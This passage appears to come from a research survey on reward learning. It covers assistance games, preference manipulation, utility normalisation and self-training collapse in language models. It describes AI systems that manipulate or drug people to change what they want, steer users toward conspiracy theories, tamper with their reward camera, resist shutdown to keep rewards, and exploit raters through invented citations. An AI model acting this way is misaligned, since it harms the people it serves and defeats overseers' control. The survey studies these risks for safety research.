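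### One fixed reward function that licenses manipulation

Armstrong also rejected Taylor's reconstruction, because a single model can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent assumes that people always act rationally. It also correctly predicts that a particular person will refuse heroin if left alone, but will want more after a forced injection. The agent can explain both facts with a compound reward function:

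$$R = I\,R_{\text{after}} + (1-I)\,R_{\text{before}}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the agent forces heroin on the person and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{after}}$ values heroin and $R_{\text{before}}$ doesn't. The agent believes the person has had this one reward function all along, so nothing it does will shift its beliefs about their values. But it will still force the drug on them if it can score 5 by doing so and 0 by leaving them alone.

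An agent that assumes people are rational also misinterprets what they say under threat. If it points a gun at someone and tells them to report that they are maximally happy, it concludes that they really like being threatened this way, when it should treat the report as a lie.

Armstrong thinks being Bayesian can even make the problem worse. A cruder learner might ignore anything people say or do after someone has forced something on them. But a Bayesian agent that knows how a person would react to a forced injection has to find a reward function that explains that reaction, even if it has never injected anyone.

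*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes a robot that can begin by manipulating a person, for example by tricking or drugging them. The person then pursues one reward function if the robot manipulated them and another if it didn't. If the robot explains the person's behaviour with a compound reward function covering both cases, it is technically immune to bias, because it is only learning which $\theta$ the person has. In practice, though, its first action determines which reward function the person will pursue, and it chooses that action by comparing the scores it expects under each.

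The robot also needs some way to compare the two outcomes. A person who wants more heroin after an injection has shown that they prefer more to none at that point, but not that they prefer being injected to being left alone. Their behaviour is compatible with many answers, so the robot's choice depends on its prior.

One commenter suggested that the standard assistance game may be unable to represent manipulation at all. In that game, both players observe the whole state of the world, while $\theta$ is hidden from the robot. To represent a change in the person's mind, a modeller would have to add another hidden state that the robot's actions can affect.

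Designers can't simply forbid compound reward functions, because many ordinary wants have the same form. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. We can describe this as two reward functions with a switch between them or as one function that values eating when hungry, and both lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, if a surgeon may operate only with the patient's consent, an assistant that wants the patient to recover has a legitimate reason to seek that consent, but it still needs to know which methods of persuasion are acceptable.

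### What each side conceded

By the end of these exchanges, Shah and Armstrong agreed on more than their opening positions suggest. Shah had claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game doesn't rig its learning, judged by that game's prior, and had never claimed that an assistance game makes a system safe. Armstrong accepted this and acknowledged having misunderstood Shah's original point. Shah accepted that considering every possible reward function, while assuming that people are rational, would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

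Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult, and doubted anyone would manage it. But Christiano saw this as a reason to criticise inverse reinforcement learning directly or look for a better model, and didn't think a second model would help. Taylor pointed out the same limit on learning from behaviour that Mindermann and Armstrong later analysed.

Christiano and Armstrong also differed over how to define an unbiased learner. Christiano called a learning process unbiased if it met the condition that Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics. Armstrong objected that an agent could force someone to answer a question at random and still meet this condition. The objection doesn't affect Christiano's main proposal, because values that are fixed before the agent's first action can't depend on a forced answer.

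Christiano, Taylor and Shah are right that treating values as a fixed unknown fact removes the incentive to rig the learning process. But Taylor's two-model agent and Armstrong's single-model agent both give someone heroin because they expect a high score once the person wants it. Designers can fix the two-model agent by making its models consistent with each other. The single-model agent's beliefs are already consistent, so it needs a better account of how people behave under pressure.

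### When the agent really can change what people want

All of this assumes that the person's values stay the same. Armstrong gives an example in which they don't. Someone feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and correctly says they wouldn't enjoy them. An AI knows that strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries. It persuades them to try some, and the person comes to love them.

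This seems fine with strawberries, but not with heroin. We also wouldn't want an AI to prevent people from ever acquiring new tastes. We could let the AI argue but not use force, but Armstrong warns that the two might be almost the same for a sufficiently powerful AI. Shah agreed that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this challenge.

Micah Carroll and colleagues study such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

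$$\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

Carroll and colleagues' model has the usual states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$. It also has a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states the person might be in, which include anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of the next state and the next $\theta$, and both can depend on what the AI does. So $\theta$ can change, whereas in an assistance game it is unknown but fixed. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, so any remaining difficulty does not come from uncertainty.

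In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values each step of being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and each step of being left alone at 10. If he sees the material, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the AI adds up Bob's reward over five steps, judging each step by what he wants at the time. Leaving him alone scores 50. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the next four, for a total of 300. By Bob's original values, showing him conspiracy theories for all five steps scores −500.

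Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, where the person starts with one and the AI can permanently switch them to the other. The AI counts reward before the switch as the original person judges it, and reward after the switch as the changed person judges it. If it plans far enough ahead, it will make the switch whenever the best long-run average reward it can get is higher with the switch than without it. Such an AI therefore changes the person when their new wants are easier to satisfy, in the sense that they allow more reward per step.

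For example, a person and a robot might cook soup together, where the person may enjoy putting onions in the pot or taking finished soups to the counter. Every soup needs three onions but only one trip to the counter, so someone who cares only about onions can get 2 more points of enjoyment from each soup than someone who cares only about deliveries. The person also comes to like whichever task they do. If they start out enjoying only deliveries, the robot can make them easier to please by blocking access to the plates until they give up and start on the onions.

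### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges what the AI does.

| Notion | Who judges each step | Does the AI gain by making the person easier to please? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Yes | Encourages changes they may not have wanted |
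| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Yes | Ignores all their earlier judgements |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | No | Can lock in their first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | No | Gives up on improving on that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | No, the constraint rules it out | May leave the AI little to do |
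| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | No | Can still influence people, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | No | The designers must decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Only if no version is worse off | Often permits only inaction |

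Under real-time and final reward, the AI has a direct incentive to make people easier to please, because it can change the person who will judge it. The incentive is stronger under final reward. If the AI can act only once, it gets more real-time reward by leaving Bob alone, because the original Bob judges that step. But it gets more final reward by converting him, since he will then give its action 100 instead of 10.

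Several training methods resemble these notions, although Carroll and colleagues had to simplify them to make the comparison. Recommender systems that maximise engagement resemble real-time reward, because they count each click when it happens. Standard training of language models from human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced their judgment. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can resemble initial reward.

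Judging outcomes by a person's initial reward function doesn't stop an AI from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant should keep encouraging him for as long as possible, even though he now rates every step −10. The encouragement makes him harder to please, so an AI can change people for the worse without any bias towards easy goals.

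Looking only one step ahead doesn't completely solve the problem either. An AI that does this won't convert the original Bob, but it may offer clickbait, which gets a better reaction now and makes people trust its recommendations less later.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one where no alternative scores higher on one of these reward functions without scoring lower on another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories.

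No formula based only on the structure of the problem can get every case right. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energised she will want more. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule that leaves Bob alone must also leave Diana on the sofa. Yet many people would approve of the nudge but not of the conspiracy theories. Strawberries and heroin raise the same difficulty, because in both cases the person objects beforehand and approves afterwards.

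### Can one fixed function absorb the changes?

A defender of assistance games might try to recast the changing preferences as an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen a notion of alignment. The modeller adds the complete history, including the person's past cognitive states, to the description of the world, then gives each finished history the score that the chosen notion assigns.

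But the resulting function may still reward the AI for changing people. If the modeller chooses real-time reward, the fixed function amounts to "give people what they want at each moment", and the best policy is still to convert Bob. As in Holtman's example of the smiling teacher, the AI can still change Bob even though it can't change its goal. Treating values as a fixed fact therefore protects Bob only if that fact includes how he would want the AI to treat changes in his mind.

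There may be no such fact. Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function covering all their past and future selves, and think designers couldn't learn it in practice even if it existed. *The Specification Trap* gives another reason for doubt, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If Berlin is right, the true utility function that the agent in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist.

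### How far recent work relaxes the assumptions

Work from 2026 relaxes some of these assumptions, but mostly one at a time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets preferences change between rounds but not in response to play, and proves that this restriction matters. Suppose the person may want any of three things but has only two signals, and the players score 1 whenever the assistant works out which thing the person wants. If an adversary can choose each round's preference after watching the earlier rounds, it can hold the players to an expected score of at most 1/2 per round. The best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would score at least 2/3, so the players fall short by at least 1/6 per round on average, however long they play. This shows that preferences that respond to play are hard to learn, but not whether an assistant would steer them, because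 the adversary is a worst-case assumption and not an assistant trying to make its own job easier.

People may also be unsure what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches someone who is still discovering their own preferences, such as by trying different film genres before settling on thrillers. What the system can learn depends on how the person learns. If we know only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, the system can identify their favourite option but may never learn how they value the others. Someone who always chooses thrillers might enjoy every genre equally or might enjoy nothing else, so an assistant that can't find a thriller may not know whether another genre would do.

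The system can learn more from someone who sometimes chooses worse options but chooses better ones more often, and whose estimates of what they enjoy become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the system can then estimate how much the person likes each option just by counting their choices. The average error shrinks as the system watches, as long as the person keeps trying everything reasonably often. But the person's true reward function stays fixed, and the system can't influence what they try. The paper leaves open what a system could learn if it also acted.

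Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the assumption that the person knows a fixed goal, and show that the robot can still be impossible to correct in the short term. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At a crucial point, someone working alone towards an L could place the next block on top or at the side, but the other shape requires it at the side. Suppose the person wants the other shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability of $b$. The person places a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people choose moves as if they were working alone, its new probability is

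$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a prior of 30%, this comes to only 46%, so the robot finishes the L. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, nothing the person does at that point can stop it. The robot has misread the person because it overlooks the possibility that they chose their move to tell it something. It isn't steering its beliefs towards an easy goal.

The paper's solution is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, which leaves no doubt, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this resolves the robot's uncertainty in a single step, whatever its prior, for a class of games in which the players can match goals to actions clearly enough. The method improves communication about a goal the person already has, but an assistant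 that could change the goal would face the same choice as the robot in the kitchen.

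## Does the bias depend on how the candidate goals are scaled?

An agent that can't influence its beliefs at all may still act mostly on the hypothesis that is cheap to satisfy. Suppose the child choosing between banking and medicine can't ask either parent, and has time to fetch only the money, worth 10 to a banker, or the stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. If banking has probability $p$, the money has an expected value of $10p$ and the stethoscope $1-p$. The child therefore takes the money whenever

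$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

A child who is 90% sure that medicine is the right career still chooses the money, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. The undecided agent in the simulation by Armstrong and colleagues was far above this threshold.

If a designer multiplies the doctor's reward function by ten, both careers offer at most 10 and the threshold rises to 1/2. The evidence doesn't change, and neither does the order in which a banker or a doctor would rank the outcomes.

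### Where the units come from

Preferences alone don't set the scale of a reward function, which matters when an agent mixes two reward functions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out that adding a constant to one of the functions is harmless, but multiplying it by a constant changes the mixture.

Adding a constant to a reward does matter to an agent that can steer its beliefs. Suppose the designer subtracts 9 from the banker's reward for every outcome. Both careers now have an attainable value of 1, so the child gains nothing by choosing the parent who will say "banker". But if the child can't ask anyone, it still takes the money whenever the probability of "banker" is above 1/11. A designer can therefore remove the incentive to steer without changing how the agent acts under uncertainty.

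The standard model of human comparisons sets a unit of value based on how consistently people choose. A hurried person might pick the better of two captions 73% of the time, and a patient person 88% of the time. The model would then put the captions one point apart for the hurried person and two points apart for the patient one, even if the captions mattered equally to both. If an agent learns one candidate goal from careful judges and another from careless ones, the gap between the goals' attainable values may only reflect how engineers collected the data.

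### When the easy goal deserves priority

Favouring the easy goal is right if both functions measure value on the same scale. In the grid world, both functions subtract 0.1 for every step. If walking is equally tiresome for bankers and doctors, the money is worth 100 steps to a banker and the stethoscope only 10 to a doctor. The child should then take the money even if medicine is somewhat more likely.

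Rescaling would do harm in such a case. Suppose the photo assistant's owner would pay £10 for sorted pictures if they want sorting, and £4 for the captions the assistant has time to write if they want captions. If there is a 60% chance that the owner wants captions, sorting is worth £4 on average and captioning £2.40. An assistant that rescaled both jobs to the same maximum would write captions, leaving its owner £1.60 worse off on average.

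A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests deliberately using this kind of exchange rate by giving an extra dollar the same value under every candidate goal. This could work very badly for goals that have no use for money, so the commenter would replace the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns. The designer still has to assume that those resources matter equally whichever goal is right.

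### Ways to compare utility functions

Philosophers have the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. In Armstrong's example, someone gives 99% credence to average utilitarianism, which scores a population by its average wellbeing, and 1% to total utilitarianism, which scores it by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, they can create one person with a wellbeing of 2 or a thousand people with a wellbeing of 1 each. The expected scores are 2 and 10.99, so the thousand people come out ahead, even though only the theory with 1% credence favours that option.

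In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a scale that gives equally probable theories "equal say" over decisions. One method rescales each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. Another equalises the variance, a measure of how widely the options' values spread around their average. A third equalises the gap between the average value and the best.

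They prefer equal variance and offer two arguments for it. The first treats each function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A function that values all options equally has no influence on a decision. The distance from any other function to the nearest such point is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so functions at equal distances have equal variance. The second argument is that a tiny increase in any theory's probability should improve the resulting decisions by the same amount, as judged by that theory. Both arguments depend on details that could be chosen differently. For example, another way of measuring distance supports equal range instead.

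Armstrong favoured equalising the gap between a random policy and the best one, but found the random policy hard to define. For example, if an agent acts by typing, a one-letter command is more likely to come up by chance than a two-letter command. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* replaces the random policy with a "random dictator", which picks a candidate goal according to its probability and then pursues it as well as possible. The method then rescales each goal's utility function so that its best policy scores 1 more than the random dictator.

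The child takes the money when the probability of banking is above the threshold in the table. In the first column of thresholds, the child can take the money, take the stethoscope or do nothing. The next column adds a second, identical pile of money, although the child can still take only one. The last column replaces the second pile with the option of running up a debt, worth −90 to a banker and 0 to a doctor. The calculations count all options equally and ignore the cost of walking.

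| Scaling | Three options | Second pile of money | Option of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Equal range | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Equal variance | 50% | 54% | 90% |
| Equal gap from average to best | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Equal gap from random dictator to best | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second pile gives the child nothing new, yet it moves two of the thresholds in opposite directions. The debt has a much larger effect, although the child would never choose it. A designer could give duplicates less weight, but would first have to decide which options count as duplicates. Armstrong worries that equal variance is also affected by details that are irrelevant to every candidate goal, such as the colour of ink in a proposal.

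### What equal influence costs

Equal range can give a lot of influence to a goal that sorts options into only two kinds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. Equal range makes that lie as bad as the worst outcome on the utilitarian scale, so she must tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the theory that forbids lying were only 0.000001%.

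Every method that equalises spread also magnifies goals with little at stake. For example, the photo assistant's easygoing owner values every result at 10. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't rescale such a function, because that would mean dividing by zero. But if the owner values captions at 10.01 and everything else at 10, rescaling makes the extra 0.01 count as much as the whole difference between success and failure under another hypothesis.

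Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss a philosophical objection to equal say. The objection is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake under a theory, we should represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it is easier to defend as a way to stop improbable theories from dominating, or as a convention for theories that have no common scale.

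A designer must also decide whether to rescale the candidate goals separately for each decision. Suppose three hypotheses are equally likely. The first ranks the options A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. If the agent chooses between two options at a time and rescales each time, every hypothesis has the same influence and the majority wins. The agent then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

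To avoid such cycles, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face. This also allows one decision to matter more than another under the same theory. They accept that people will seldom know enough to apply the method, because they aim to say what makes a choice right rather than to supply the practical procedure that a value learner would need.

Random dictator scaling avoids some of these problems but counts probability twice. Suppose banking has a probability of 60%. The random dictator then already does fairly well for a banker, so the banker's function must be scaled up more than the doctor's to reach a gap of 1. After the agent multiplies by the probabilities, banking has 2.25 times the weight of medicine instead of 1.5 times. With equal maxima, the child would accept a compromise that achieved 65% of the best result for each career,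 but with random dictator scaling it would reject the compromise and take the money.

### Gaps that reopen

Giving the goals equal maximum attainable scores removes the incentive to steer only while the agent's abilities stay the same. Suppose a designer multiplies the photo assistant's score for captions by 2.5, raising the best possible captioning score from 4 to 10, the same as for sorting. If the assistant then acquires face-recognition software, it can caption the whole collection, which would have scored 10 on the original scale and now scores 25. Captioning is now the easy goal, so the assistant prefers it unless sorting has a probability above 71%.

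The designer could recalculate the scale after every change, but each caption would then count for only 40% as much as before, just because captions had become easier to write. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises the same difficulty for someone who doesn't know how large the universe is. If they fix the scale and then learn the universe's size, they will put nearly all their effort into total utilitarianism if it is larger than expected, and almost none if it is smaller. Armstrong considered a separate scale for each possible size, which would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes, but did not settle on an answer.

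In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong suggests using normalisation to prevent manipulation. When a robot could explain a person's behaviour by a compound reward function, its designers would adjust the prior so that manipulating the person and leaving them alone offered comparable value. There would then be "no bias pressure" towards either. But the designers would first have to distinguish these functions from ordinary wants, which can take the same form. Even if they succeeded, the robot would be indifferent to whether it manipulated someone, for example by drugging them.

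### An agent unsure what its reward measures

Rescaling the candidate goals doesn't help if they are rival explanations of the same number. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives rewards and has to work out what they depend on. Cohen explains the paper's main example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward.

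The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Its reward is either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The second is much easier to satisfy, because the agent could put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera instead of improving the world. By trying this, the agent also learns which hypothesis is correct. The reward matches what the camera sees, so the agent rejects the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box, which its designers hoped it would adopt.

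This agent hasn't rigged its learning, because it can't choose the result of the test and it draws the right conclusion about where its rewards come from. The problem is the evidence. People can reward the agent only through some physical signal, and no observation can show that they meant something beyond that signal.

The agent may run the test even if it strongly favours the intended hypothesis. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and covering the camera earns 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true. The test takes one step and, at worst, earns nothing if the box hypothesis is true. If the agent cares about $N$ steps and gives the camera hypothesis probability $p$, the test is worthwhile when

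$$0.4Np > 0.6(1-p)$$

With 1,000 steps ahead, any probability above about 0.15% is enough, compared with 23% when there are only five. This is why Cohen argues in a forum comment that an agent with a long horizon and a test that requires little sacrifice would probably try tampering "just in case".

The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
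2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the intended hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its available actions include some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

Under the last two assumptions, tampering with the camera leads to catastrophe. People would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so an agent that wants reward for a long time must also stop them from interfering. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

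The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, which Cohen accepts is false for an agent that only plays chess. The hypothesis "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates the game and reports the result, so the agent would never test which is true. Cohen thinks the camera hypothesis adds little complexity for an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job. In the numerical example, the box hypothesis would have to be about 670 times as probable as its rival to prevent the test. Nobody has measured these odds in a real system.

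Designers might try to create such a bias by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the agent could still believe its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Enough of these exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated to take seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate that possibility.

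A more basic objection is that training an agent with rewards does not necessarily make it want them. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. The interviewer on Hear This Idea compares training to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, which can produce skilled dogs that know nothing about the selection. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their goal.

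Cohen answers that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives, whereas a training algorithm can also test behaviour in imagined situations. Evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a good model of the world could have prepared for them. Cohen also argues that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, which gives it a reason to tamper with that observation, whether or not we call the observation reward.

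This reply works best for agents that must discover their goals while in use. A system that learned one fixed task in training may not need to infer where its rewards came from. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a learned model of the world. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that plans with such a model, so both could be right about the agents they describe.

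## What happens when a system helps produce the data that set its reward?

If engineers collect all their ratings before they train a policy, the policy cannot influence the ratings. But engineers can also collect ratings in rounds. In each round, the policy writes answers, people or other models judge them, and engineers refit the reward model to the new judgements. They then train the policy against the updated reward model before the next round. From the second round onwards, the reward depends partly on the policy's earlier answers.

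### How a policy can move its own reward

The policy's output determines what the judges see, so the reward model learns little about kinds of answer that the policy no longer produces. An answer can also influence its own rating, for example if its confident tone convinces a rater that a mistake is correct. When users rate the answers, the policy affects who rates them, because people who dislike its answers may leave. If the policy judges its own answers, each update also changes the judge.

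Training can select such behaviour even if the policy plans nothing. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers happen to contain an invented citation, and raters prefer those answers 73% of the time. Under the standard model of comparisons, the reward model will score them one point higher than the rest. Engineers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a study of training without correct answers, give the best policy under such a penalty as

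$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of an invented citation by about 2.7. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and the raters don't catch on, five rounds raise the share of answers with invented citations from 1% to 60%. The policy doesn't need to represent the raters at all.

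The reward model stays fixed within each round, so this kind of selection favours answers for their current score, not for their effect on the next reward model. Training would not reinforce an answer that scored badly now but made future raters more lenient. Selecting for such answers would require comparing results across rounds, as would happen if developers ran the whole cycle several times and kept the policy with the highest final reward.

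### Rigging, error or exploitation

A policy can score well for bad work through rigging, errors in the reward model, or exploitation of a fixed objective (reward hacking). Reward-model errors arise whatever the policy does, for instance because the raters can't check facts. These faults often occur together, as with the invented citations, where the raters made a mistake and the policy exploited it.

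Engineers can check for rigging by refitting the reward model on data that the policy had no part in producing. If the learned objective changes, the policy's behaviour was probably influencing it. If the same mistake reappears, the raters or the fitting method caused it. If the designers chose a fixed objective instead of learning one, the policy cannot have rigged it and must be exploiting it.

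### Why agreement pays

A language model can also supply its own labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this on maths problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model writes 32 answers to each problem, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one, whether or not it is correct. The method relies on an answer being more likely to be correct if the model keeps arriving at it. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the same problems it will be tested on.

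Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time, and takes a vote among three samples. A wrong sample earns a reward if at least one of the other two agrees with it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. For a correct sample, the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Training therefore favours the wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the average push towards an answer with probability $p$ as

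$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive whenever $p$ is above 1/2, whether or not the answer is correct. In the example, it is 0.048 towards the wrong answer. Training on true labels would instead give a push of 0.24 towards the correct answer.

As the wrong answer's share grows from 60% to 100%, the average reward rises from 0.76 to 1 and accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The reward would have risen by the same amount if the more common answer had been correct, so an engineer who watches only the reward can't tell the two cases apart.

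When two answers start almost level, chance decides which one takes over. In an illustrative simulation from *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the answer that started second won 30% of the time. The researchers also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and treated a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer overtook the winner in any of them.

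*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training in three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Overall scores hid much of this decline because the models also became more consistent on problems they could already solve. On a set of 500 maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of them, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The extent of the decline depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8% of the same problems, and its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.1%.

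### Where training collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues found that self-labelled training at first worked about as well as training on true answers. On a large set of competition problems, performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By the end, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Because the reward depends only on agreement, giving one answer to everything earns the maximum.

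Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw a similar collapse in a general-purpose model, but not in one that had done extra training on mathematics. The number of training problems matters too:

| Study | Model | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 competition problems | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
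| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 competition problems | Small gains, no collapse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | Stable for 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 science problems | Brief gains, collapse after 500 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024 maths or science problems | Lasting gains |

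He and colleagues varied the training settings widely and found that this mostly affected the timing of the collapse. With the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. But they also trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong, and the model's accuracy improved on two other sets of problems.

### How wrong labels can teach, and when they stop

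*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for this last result. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

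This works because the errors point in different directions and cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when both point the same way. Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. When they flipped 20% by a single rule based on answer length, it fell to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. An ordinary reward model gave a cosine of 0.98, slightly but measurably below 1, because its preferences for certain kinds of answer recur on every problem.

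Updates that agree closely at each step can still lead to different results. After 20 steps with self-labelling, the model's most common answer was correct on 77.2% of 500 test problems, up from 74.7%. With true labels, it was correct on 84.5%. These runs were too short to reach the kind of collapse seen elsewhere.

Ding's model suggests why errors that start out separate may end up pointing the same way. Each of $N$ problems has a parameter of its own, and all of them share another that pushes every answer in the same direction. Each problem's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared one receives all of it. If most problems are still undecided, a chance lean in the shared parameter can grow and take over before they settle on separate answers. This happens once $N$ passes a threshold $N_c$, which roughly satisfies

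$$\lambda^2 N_c\,\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)} \approx \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance lean, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, $F(a)$ is the push at the problems' initial confidence $a$, and $F^\star$ is the largest value the push can take. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and each problem leaning about 62% towards one answer, the threshold was about 536 problems.

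Ding then trained a small neural network to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version that could not shift all its answers together never collapsed. When Ding added back an adjustable shared bias, collapse returned, and nearly every run failed once the bias was strong enough. Predictions based on the network without training on votes were less successful. They matched the outcome in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced did not preserve accuracy. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the sums.

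### What freezing the labels reveals

Voting is a riggable way to learn the correct answer. If a model answers "7" to every problem, the voting rule labels 7 as correct for every problem. Taking the labels from a stored copy of the original model stops this rigging, because always answering "7" then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 7. But the stored labels can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the copy has a 65% chance of choosing the wrong label in a vote of three, and when it does, training teaches the model that mistake.

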